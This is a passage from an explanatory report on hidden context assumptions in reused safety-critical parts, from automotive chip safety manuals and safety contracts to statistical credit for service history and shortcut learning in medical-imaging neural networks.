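| ASR7 | After a fault, either the software reacts or an external watchdog resets the chip |
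| ASR8 | The safe state of the whole system is compatible with these reactions |

A watchdog is a timer that resets the chip unless the software signals regularly that it is still running. The manual makes it the "End user's responsibility" to check the final application against all eight assumptions.

An integrator who wants to use the chip for an ASIL D steering function can see at once that ASR1 fails. ASR2 is harder to check because it contains no number. The time the chip needs to detect a fault depends mainly on how fast its software tests run, which may depend on how much memory and how many peripherals they cover. If a test runs every 100 ms, a fault can go unnoticed for up to 100 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m. Only the integrator can decide whether that is acceptable, because it depends on the function.

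ASR8 addresses a mistake made on Ariane 5, where shutting down one guidance unit was safe only while the other kept working. An integrator checking a similar assumption for the first unit would have had to ask what the rocket would do without guidance data.

ASR5 shows the options when an assumption fails. Suppose the integrator also wants the chip to record usage statistics, which are unrelated to safety. The integrator could move this function to another chip, develop it to the same ASIL as the safety functions, or keep the two kinds of software together and show that the statistics function cannot disturb the others. ZVEI describes several techniques for the last option. For example, the program can store each safety-related value a second time with all its bits inverted. If the statistics function overwrites one copy by mistake, the two no longer match.

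In addition to the eight assumptions, STMicroelectronics lists 76 safety mechanisms and conditions of use, and ranks 55 of them as highly recommended. Leaving out one of these may invalidate the safety claims in the manual. Only two of the 76 are always active without action by the integrator. However, the list covers every module that any chip in the family may have, and an integrator can exclude modules that the safety functions do not use, given evidence that they do not interfere.

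Some conditions would be hard for an outsider to guess. The program should do each safety-relevant calculation twice and compare the results to detect brief disturbances in the processor. But a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, may remove the second calculation as unnecessary. The chip would then perform only one calculation, although the source code would still show two. STMicroelectronics warns of this problem and leaves the integrator to prevent it.

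### Strong and weak contracts

Writing before the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues objected in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard gave little guidance on how to record and check context assumptions. They proposed strong safety contracts, which must hold in every system for which the part is intended, and weak ones, which hold only in some of those systems. A weak contract's guarantee applies if its own assumption and all the strong assumptions are true. An integrator who does not need that guarantee can ignore the contract.

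They tested this on software for wheel loaders, construction machines that lift material with a hydraulic arm. The software moves the arm to a recorded position at the push of a button. The researchers identified two hazards, unintended arm movement and a hydraulic leak that sprays flammable mist onto a hot surface. They derived six software safety requirements, five at ASIL B and one at ASIL A, and wrote six contracts.

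They then reused the software in two machines from one product line. The larger machine works on closed construction sites and takes about 10 seconds to raise its loaded arm. The smaller one is often used in public places and raises its arm twice as fast.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Large machine | Small machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong 1 | Speed limit setting is at most 20 km/h | Function is off above the limit | Met | Met |
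| Strong 2 | Lever signal is within its normal range | Function is off if the operator moves the lever or another input is out of range | Met | Met |
| Strong 3 | Timer is set to 1–1.2 times the arm's raising time | Function is off if a movement takes longer than the timer allows | Met | Met |
| Weak 4 | Angle sensor and recorded position give no wrong values | Software sends no wrong values to the hydraulics | Not met | Not met |
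| Weak 5 | No false button signal and no missing lever signal | Software sends no unrequested commands | Met | Met |
| Weak 6 | Sensor, recorded position and hydraulics are accurate enough | Arm stops within 0.04 radians of the recorded position | Not met | Met |

The third strong contract prevents an easy mistake in software reuse, which is copying a timer setting from a large machine to a small one. The timer stops the arm if it takes much longer than usual to rise, because the hydraulics may be leaking. The contract allows 10 to 12 seconds on the large machine but only about 5 to 6 on the small one. A 12-second setting on the small machine would violate the assumption, and a leak could continue for more than twice as long as the arm normally takes to rise.

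The last contract breaks down a stopping error of 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees. The sensor may be off by 0.02 radians, the software's command by 0.01 and the hydraulics by 0.01. The contract assumes the recorded position adds no error. For the small machine, which often does precise work near people, the engineers used a better sensor and added an error-detecting code to protect the recorded position. The large machine works in a controlled area and does not need this precision, so they treated its stopping accuracy as a matter of ordinary quality.

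The fourth contract failed on both machines. Meeting it on the small machine would have cost too much, but the sixth contract already covered the accuracy it needed. With a single list of mandatory assumptions, the engineers would have had to meet the fourth one anyway or justify deviating from it.

Šljivo and colleagues then used the contracts that held to generate part of each machine's safety argument, in a partly automated process. The small machine's argument covered all six requirements, but the large machine's left out two, on stopping accuracy and on the timer. They explain why accuracy did not count as a safety matter on the large machine, but give no specific reason for leaving out the timer. The large machine still had to satisfy the timer contract, because it is a strong contract.

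The case shows that one set of contracts can describe a real difference between two machines. It included no comparison with engineers who worked without the method, so it does not show that the method helps engineers miss fewer assumptions. The researchers matched assumed and actual requirements by hand and judged by inspection whether the contracts were sufficient. The method also needs contracts for the rest of the machine, which an integrator may not have.

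In a report version of the same work, Šljivo and colleagues describe how comparing contracts can reveal a missing assumption. In their example, one component's timing contract depends on the compiler settings, while a related component's contract does not mention them. An integrator who compares the two can ask whether the second component also depends on those settings. This works only if at least one contract's author thought of the condition.

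### Long lists and vague conditions

Safety manuals can be long. The STM8AF manual has 60 pages, STMicroelectronics' *Safety Manual for SPC570S family* (2015) has 61, and its *SPC574K72xx safety manual* (2014) has 109. The last two are for ASIL D. An integrator with several such chips has to check several manuals, and one manual often covers chips with different features. In *Safety Manual S32k116*, a question on a forum of the chip maker NXP, an engineer asks which listed safety measures apply to one particular chip and whether it contains a certain clock circuit. One question is little evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that even deciding which conditions apply can be difficult.

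The list can also change after a chip is on sale. NXP notified customers that it had revised the safety manual for its S32K3 chips from version 5 to version 6. An integrator who had already checked the old version would need to read the revision history and decide whether to repeat any checks, even though the chips in the cars had not changed.

Some conditions are too vague to check. Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* asks for "proper bypass caps", which are capacitors that smooth the supply voltage, on all power supplies, but does not state how large they must be. Another condition asks the integrator to have a second chip read certain status signals "as needed for the application". The designers of Eiffel required that a client be able to check every precondition, and neither phrase meets that requirement without further information.

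An integrator could also reasonably read these conditions as either mandatory or advisory. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that the integrator "shall" verify and fulfil every assumption of use, and defines "shall" as binding and "should" as a recommendation. But the conditions on power supplies, clock signals and status signals all use "should".

The STM8AF manual has a similar problem. Its detailed description of the safety mechanism CLK_SM_2 requires an external watchdog, but its summary list calls it an "independent watchdog", which is the name of a timer inside the chip. An integrator who reads only the summary might use the internal timer. Other entries in the summary specify an external watchdog, so a careful reader would probably notice the conflict.

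The last complaint is that suppliers leave too much of the safety work to the integrator. When software from Renesas, another chip maker, covers a safety mechanism only in part, Renesas lists the mechanism as an assumption of use, and the integrator has to complete it. Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* requires the integrator's program to monitor the chip's status and return the chip to a safe state after a fault. Some of the software it describes may not be available from Microchip. ZVEI warns that firms can easily overlook this effort when they consider using an SEooC. The part may then seem cheaper than it is, and a team that discovers the work late may be tempted to rush the checks.

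### Why suppliers still work this way

The chip maker Texas Instruments (2023) explains that supporting functional safety independently of the final application requires several assumptions about the system. For one of its processor families, it assumes that the power supply or another external device can detect when the processor stops responding. Analysing the chip more carefully would not remove the need for such an assumption, because a chip that has stopped completely cannot report its own failure.

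The supplier and its customers also know different things. STMicroelectronics based its failure analysis on detailed information about the microcontroller's design, and it shares the full evaluation report only under a confidentiality agreement. It does not know the vehicle, the hazards or the other parts, but its customers do. The SEooC process lets them exchange conclusions without either side disclosing everything it knows.

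A supplier could instead develop a special version of the part for every vehicle. This would remove some assumptions, but it would require extra development and could lose the benefit of experience from other projects. A general-purpose part usually includes functions that a particular car doesn't need. Aviation projects must remove such code, as ZVEI notes, while ISO 26262 allows it to stay if it is shown that the car never activates it. If a supplier removes the code for one customer, the resulting version no longer benefits from that experience. (ISO 26262 also has a separate route for reusing parts based on their past service.) An integrator who keeps unneeded code has to make sure that it is inactive, which the alignment function on Ariane 5 was not.

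The SEooC process is a clear improvement on what happened with Ariane 5. A safety manual lists a part's restrictions, as the Inquiry Board wanted, and the integrator has to compare them with the actual vehicle. But a manual would have helped with Ariane 5 only if it had stated the limit on horizontal bias as a condition on the rocket's flight.

Suppliers could address much of the criticism by giving numbers instead of words like "proper", using one name for each mechanism, and separating strong conditions from weak ones. Assumptions the supplier never noticed are harder to address, because the supplier cannot list them, even though ZVEI expects suppliers to communicate all the conditions they assume the user will fulfil.

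A systematic failure analysis reduces this problem for hardware. STMicroelectronics went through the ways each module of the chip can fail and looked for a safety mechanism for each failure. This can uncover conditions that nobody would have thought of if asked to list assumptions. The analysis is most useful when engineers know what the modules should do and how they can break.

The standard is less useful when a system performs badly although nothing in it is broken, because ISO limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctions. It excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works without a fault. The detector that responds to shadows, for example, can miss a stalled car while its chip, memory and program all work correctly. Two other documents cover safety in systems where this can happen: UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, which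 concerns artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

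## Does good service in one system show that a part will work in another?

Several standards let engineers who reuse a part count its service record, such as ten years in a million cars without a reported failure, as evidence of safety. But the record covers only the situations that the part has met. Engineers describe these situations with an operational profile, which states how often each kind of input or situation occurs where the part is used. The profile usually changes when the part moves to a new system.

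### What the standards accept

Part 8 of ISO 26262, on supporting processes, includes a "proven in use argument". It lets an engineer rely on a part's past service instead of showing that its makers followed the standard. In the example in the Part 10 guideline (ISO, 2012), engineers define the part they want to reuse, analyse what has changed, and set target values for the service record.

In 2024 ISO published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8926, which is still current and covers existing software that was not developed to ISO 26262. Among other things, engineers must determine whether the software needs external safety mechanisms, such as the Therac-20's interlocks, to detect and control its failures.

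IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4. It also offers a statistical way to evaluate existing software, with an annex that relates the amount of failure-free operation to the reliability an engineer may claim. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls this annex "sparse and sometimes misleading". Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply want to put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL.

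Medical software often contains SOUP (software of unknown provenance), which lacks adequate records of how it was developed. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires the manufacturer to specify what the SOUP must do and what hardware and software it needs to work. These two specifications come close to a contract. The manufacturer must also check any list of known faults that the supplier publishes.

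A good service record counts for little when the manufacturer determines the software's safety class, because for that purpose the standard sets the probability of a software failure at 1. According to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment still applied in July 2026. The committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition and was preparing another draft, so the second edition may not appear before 2029.

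### How many clean hours are enough?

Suppose a part fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, that probability would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who has seen T hours without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 3/T. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/T.

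| Failure rate to show, per hour | IEC 61508 level | Clean hours needed (95%) | Time for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Stricter than SIL 4 | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Engineers have required failure rates near the bottom of this table for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. If engineers tested ten copies at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take about 114 years.

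They also examined the possible shortcut of measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolating. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini studied the same difficulty in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

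Products in service can accumulate operating hours much faster than a laboratory can. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach three billion hours in a little over eight years. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the hours to come from the same version of the software, and few cars now go eight years without a software update.

The calculation also depends on conditions that a service record may not meet. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for systems that act only on demand. The tests must follow the same distribution as the demands in operation, each run must be independent of the others, and every failure must be detected. There must be more than 100 tests, all successful.

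A nuclear protection system can come close to meeting these conditions. When a reading leaves the safe range, the system shuts the reactor down and then returns to its initial state, so one run does not affect the next. The correct response is also easy to determine, because every simulated incident should cause a shutdown. At the British power station Sizewell B, the protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

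Ladkin and Littlewood contrast this with a typical client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the number in the table. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on what has happened since it started, so everything between start-up and shut-down counts as one very long input. The same sequence, with the same timing, will almost never occur again. Even separate runs may not be independent. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because it uses the contents to generate random numbers.

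### The same hours in a different system

If a part has run for 10 million hours without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10 million per hour, or one failure in about 380 years of continuous running. If the part can fail only when its message queue is full, and the queue filled once every 1,000 hours, then it filled 10,000 times without causing a failure. The probability that the part fails when the queue fills is therefore at most 3 in 10,000.

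| How often the queue is full in the new system | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours, as before | 3 in 10 million per hour |
| Once an hour, 1,000 times as often | 3 in 10,000 per hour |
| Once an hour, but never in the old system | No bound from the record |

In the second case, the part could fail about once every five months of continuous running, and its record would still be unsurprising. In the third, it could fail every hour. The part may be perfect, but 10 million hours without a failure can't show that it is.

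Engineers seldom know which condition is the dangerous one. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore divide the demands on a system into classes and work out the worst case. Suppose the system passed N tests, a share p̂ᵢ of them in class i, and class i will make up a share pᵢ of the demands in operation. The bound on the probability of failure per demand is then approximately

(largest value of pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) × ln(1/α)/N

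where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 3. If the two profiles match, every ratio is 1 and the formula gives the usual 3/N. Otherwise, the class whose share has grown most determines the result, because that is where a fault could do the most additional harm without having shown up in the tests.

In one numerical example, a system has passed 3,000 tests, which puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on its probability of failure. Only six of those tests, or 0.2%, belonged to the rarest class. If that class's share rises to 10.2% in operation, the formula raises the bound by a factor of 51, to about 5%. The formula is conservative, and an exact calculation gives 4%. Fairly few extra tests are needed to lower the bound. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, it falls to about 0.2%. With 300 more tests of each of the five classes, it stays at 0.1% even if the share of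 any class is 10 percentage points higher than expected.

Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter and require the inputs in the new system to have the same distribution as those in the old one. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records contain no such episode because maintenance doesn't count as normal operation. If that combination occasionally comes up in a new application, the software will fail there, even if the two input distributions otherwise match.

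Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives the same answer for this example, because the part may fail every time an untested class occurs. Designers of a nuclear protection system have a list of the incidents it must handle, so they can compare the old and new shares, but an engineer who does not know that the maintenance mode exists won't give it a class of its own.

In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, the developer of a moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The program had no function that needed a location, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependency. But when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free service in places with good GPS reception would have revealed the dependency, because service tests an unknown context assumption only if the old context sometimes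 violates it.

### What long service is good for

*Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study commissioned by the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work. The paper argues that a widely used product can become very reliable because its users report faults and its developers correct them. Between them, these users will try many combinations of inputs that no analyst would think of. A newly written replacement may be better documented, but it starts with all its faults uncorrected.

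Their argument has a mathematical form. After a total usage time t, the mean time to failure is at least

e × t/(N × d)

where e is about 2.718, N is the number of faults at release, and d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before somebody fixes it. The formula works because frequent faults show up early and rare ones contribute little, so there is a limit to how much trouble the remaining faults can cause. A product released with 100 faults and used for a total of 10,000 years would fail no more than once in about 270 years on average, if developers fixed each fault after its first failure.

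The guaranteed figure drops to 27 years if each fault has to cause ten failures before anybody fixes it, perhaps because the failures look as harmless as the Therac-20's blown fuses. If a new release adds ten faults and has been in use for only 100 years in total, those faults alone also bring the figure down to about 27 years. Bishop and colleagues conclude that a product whose makers keep adding functions may never become more reliable overall, and may even get worse.

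The defenders' case is therefore strongest for a small, stable program whose users report failures and whose developers correct them. It also assumes a stable operational profile. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) plots the formula against data from a commercial teleswitch, whose reliability dropped suddenly early in the product's life. Bishop suggests that the drop might have occurred when the device went from field trials to full use, but does not establish the cause.

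Even in the Health and Safety Executive study, service history is only one part of the case. Its example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on safety measures for explosive dusts. The program had to meet SIL 2, which allowed a dangerous result in at most 1 in 100 consultations. It relied on Microsoft Windows, a C++ compiler and a system for the language Prolog. The main evidence available beforehand for these products was their large number of users and their suppliers' track records.

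The developers also ran statistical tests of the finished program to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, used a form of arithmetic that reveals unstable calculations, and redisplayed the user's inputs so that the user could spot corrupted data. They accepted the risk of a Windows failure because the user would see a crash or a freeze. That reasoning is sound for a desktop advisory program but would not be for a program that controls brakes. In the finished safety case, field data was one of twelve kinds of evidence, and it supported only the claim that the run-time software worked correctly.

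### Partial credit for old evidence

Bishop's 2002 paper describes a way to adjust a reliability bound without a list of outside conditions. The method represents the operational profile by how often each section of the program runs, which a computer can count. Suppose a program has two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of the runs through one of them. If users later divide their runs equally between the branches, the bound on the failure probability rises 17 times. If the testers had divided their runs equally, no later change in the split would raise the bound.

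This assumes that a faulty section fails more often only if it runs more often. Bishop acknowledged that the assumption is "open to challenge", because the same code can receive more of the values that make it fail. This happened on Ariane 5, where reused code received new velocity values, so counting executions would probably have given no warning.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. A complete prior is very hard to justify for a system that has never failed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead makes only a few statements that they can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and takes the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

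Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. They object to the usual practice of either accepting all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, the assessor makes three statements:

- with 80% confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios;
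- with 80% confidence, the same holds for summer scenarios;
- with 90% confidence, the failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method gives a confidence of 84.4%. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the confidence rises to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount, so one summer scenario is worth roughly eight winter ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, presumably because it can't remove the 10% chance the assessor gives to summer being worse.

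The result is only as reliable as that 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it with the share of adverse scenarios, which in their example falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but they do not derive the 90% from these figures. The total may also fall while one kind of scenario becomes more common. Summer might bring less rain but far more cyclists, and by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the kind of scenario that has grown most matters more than the total. The numbers are illustrative, so the example shows how the method works but not how much weight to give real winter driving.

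The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that a failure occurred. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to use it cautiously.

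It can be hard even to tell whether the monitor failed. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model the other road users. Salako and Muhammad also describe logs that label each decision with its conditions, such as a dry city street in daylight at 10 to 15 m/s. These labels would let a later integrator compare the old profile with the new one, at least for the recorded conditions.

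Salako and Muhammad also cite work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company introduces self-driving cars in stages. The company needs to show only that the cars are likely to operate without failure for a limited period. If they do, the new evidence supports a stronger claim for the next stage. This limits the risk while there is still little evidence, and much of the evidence comes from the roads the cars will actually use.

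## What do learned models depend on that their makers do not know?

The developer whose program failed near a GPS jammer had at least tried to avoid depending on GPS signals. The makers of a neural network have less control over what it depends on, because they don't write the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. They choose a design for the network, collect examples with the right answers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network until its answers match. The resulting rule may depend on anything in the examples that helps predict the answers, including things nobody noticed.

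### How a shortcut gets in

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same placement, but it did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. It had learned to tell them apart by position, whereas a person would have used shape.

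Training looks for a rule f with a low average error on the training distribution P, the source from which the examples come:

R(f) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over P

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. If shape and position give the same answer for every picture from P, the two rules have the same R, and nothing in the data favours shape. Testing does not help, because developers usually test on a held-out random part of the same collection, where position predicts the answer just as well. Such a test reveals overfitting, where a rule works only on the training examples. To expose the shortcut, the test data must include pictures for which shape and position give different answers.

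The network's design partly determines which of several equally good rules it learns. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this example. Common training methods also favour simple rules, and once a simple pattern works, using more patterns does little to reduce the usual measure of error. Collecting more data rarely helps. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so even a network trained on many more photographs can recognise cows by the grass and miss a cow on a beach.

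People easily overlook shortcuts because they expect a system that gives the same answers as a human to use the same methods. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote in which rats, which see colour poorly, seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint.

Nobody ever held the assumption that stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and it is not in the program's text. It exists only in the effect of many numerical weights. The unwritten assumptions in earlier examples were different, because the Ariane partners had discussed horizontal bias, and in a case of architectural mismatch, a programmer can read the code to find out that a package runs its own event loop.

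### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient care network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

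The AUC measures performance as the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was probably higher because the network could tell the two sources apart, and more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

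A separate network, trained to recognise the source of an image, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

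To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each source varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
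| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own sources. The network that scored best on its own sources scored worst in Indiana, so a developer without outside data would have picked that one.

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had images showing pneumonia. The 95% interval for the lowest score, 0.641, is 0.552 to 0.730. In two of the five comparisons without artificial groups, the drop at the outside hospital was too small to be statistically significant. Training on both sources gave a score of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than training on either alone, so the additional data probably helped.

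The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers learned that the scanners differed only when they later looked through the images by hand.

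### Markers, shoulders and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. Every systematic difference between the collections then predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks. They took the images of infected patients from a collection of 408, gathered largely from figures in scientific publications, and the other images from the NIH. The networks did very well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

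The researchers used explanation methods to find suspicious image regions, then edited those regions to check whether they affected the network's output. They swapped the left-right markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. This raised the odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the uninfected patient's image about a millionfold. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had such an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the infected patients in the training data tended to be positioned that way.

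DeGrave and colleagues expected less trouble from a second dataset, in which all the images came from one Spanish region. Networks trained on it also did well on images from their own sources but poorly on images from elsewhere, and simpler networks were no better.

Their most problematic finding for an integrator is that testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that predicts the disease by detecting sex from the X-ray will score well at both. In the study, some differences in patient positioning carried over between the two datasets. The researchers concluded that signs of the disease accounted for a minority of their networks' performance, less than one would infer from the outside test alone.

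### A prediction that depends on treatment

The X-ray networks depended on how people made the images, but a model can also depend on what people do after they see its output. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from the mid-1990s, a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient features.

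Another model in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The prediction depends on the context assumption that asthma patients receive intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted a low risk would make that assumption false.

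The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in the neural networks. They still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, if those women had also received especially good care. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that a person could see and change.

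Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It predicted lower risk for patients with asthma and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The earlier caution therefore seems justified.

Medical data contain other traces of what doctors have already done. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of collapsed lungs in which the chest drain used as treatment is easier to see than the collapse. A network that looks for the drain would miss the patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

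### Equal scores, different models

In the examples so far, the training data made a shortcut useful. But networks trained on the same data often have different weaknesses, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it.

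In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. Their accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images, so a developer could not have used it to pick the copies that handled pixelation better.

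The effect also appeared when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start of the last training stage. The versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of them gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the difference in variation was statistically significant.

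D'Amour and colleagues describe the usual test as evidence for a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 satisfy the same such contract, yet they depend on different conditions. If a supplier retrains a car's obstacle detector with a new random seed and it passes every test the old version passed, the integrator still can't assume it will work on the wet, badly lit roads where the old version happened to work. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the DeGrave team created and audited hundreds of models because of this randomness in training.

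If a model scores better on the training data by using a shortcut, someone has to change the data or the task. But if the shortcut scores no better than other solutions, a good model may already exist among the trained copies, and the developers need further tests to find it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific claim about the model's behaviour. For example, developers can compare results for different groups of patients, use data from a new camera, or change one feature that should not affect the output and see whether it does.

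### Has scale solved the problem?

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BiT, a larger image classifier trained on far more data. The greater scale raised average accuracy on the pixelated images from 19.7% to 55.5% and reduced the variation between copies from 2.4 points to 0.8. The copies were still not interchangeable, because their accuracy varied about eight times as much on pixelated images as on the usual test, and about twenty times as much on low-contrast images.

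More recently, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area as shortcuts. If most training questions about geography had the same grammatical form, for example, a model might treat that form as a sign of geography, whatever the words meant. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that the two models were trained on the dataset containing the link. An integrator who buys access to a model would face the same difficulty, since it is hard to trace a failure to the training data without knowing what the data were.

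*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that false associations in training text produce confident errors that persist in larger models. These errors also escape common methods for detecting false statements, which look for signs of uncertainty or compare repeated answers to the same question. For example, a model that has learned to guess people's nationality from their surnames may give the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence, and these methods would then classify the answer as reliable.

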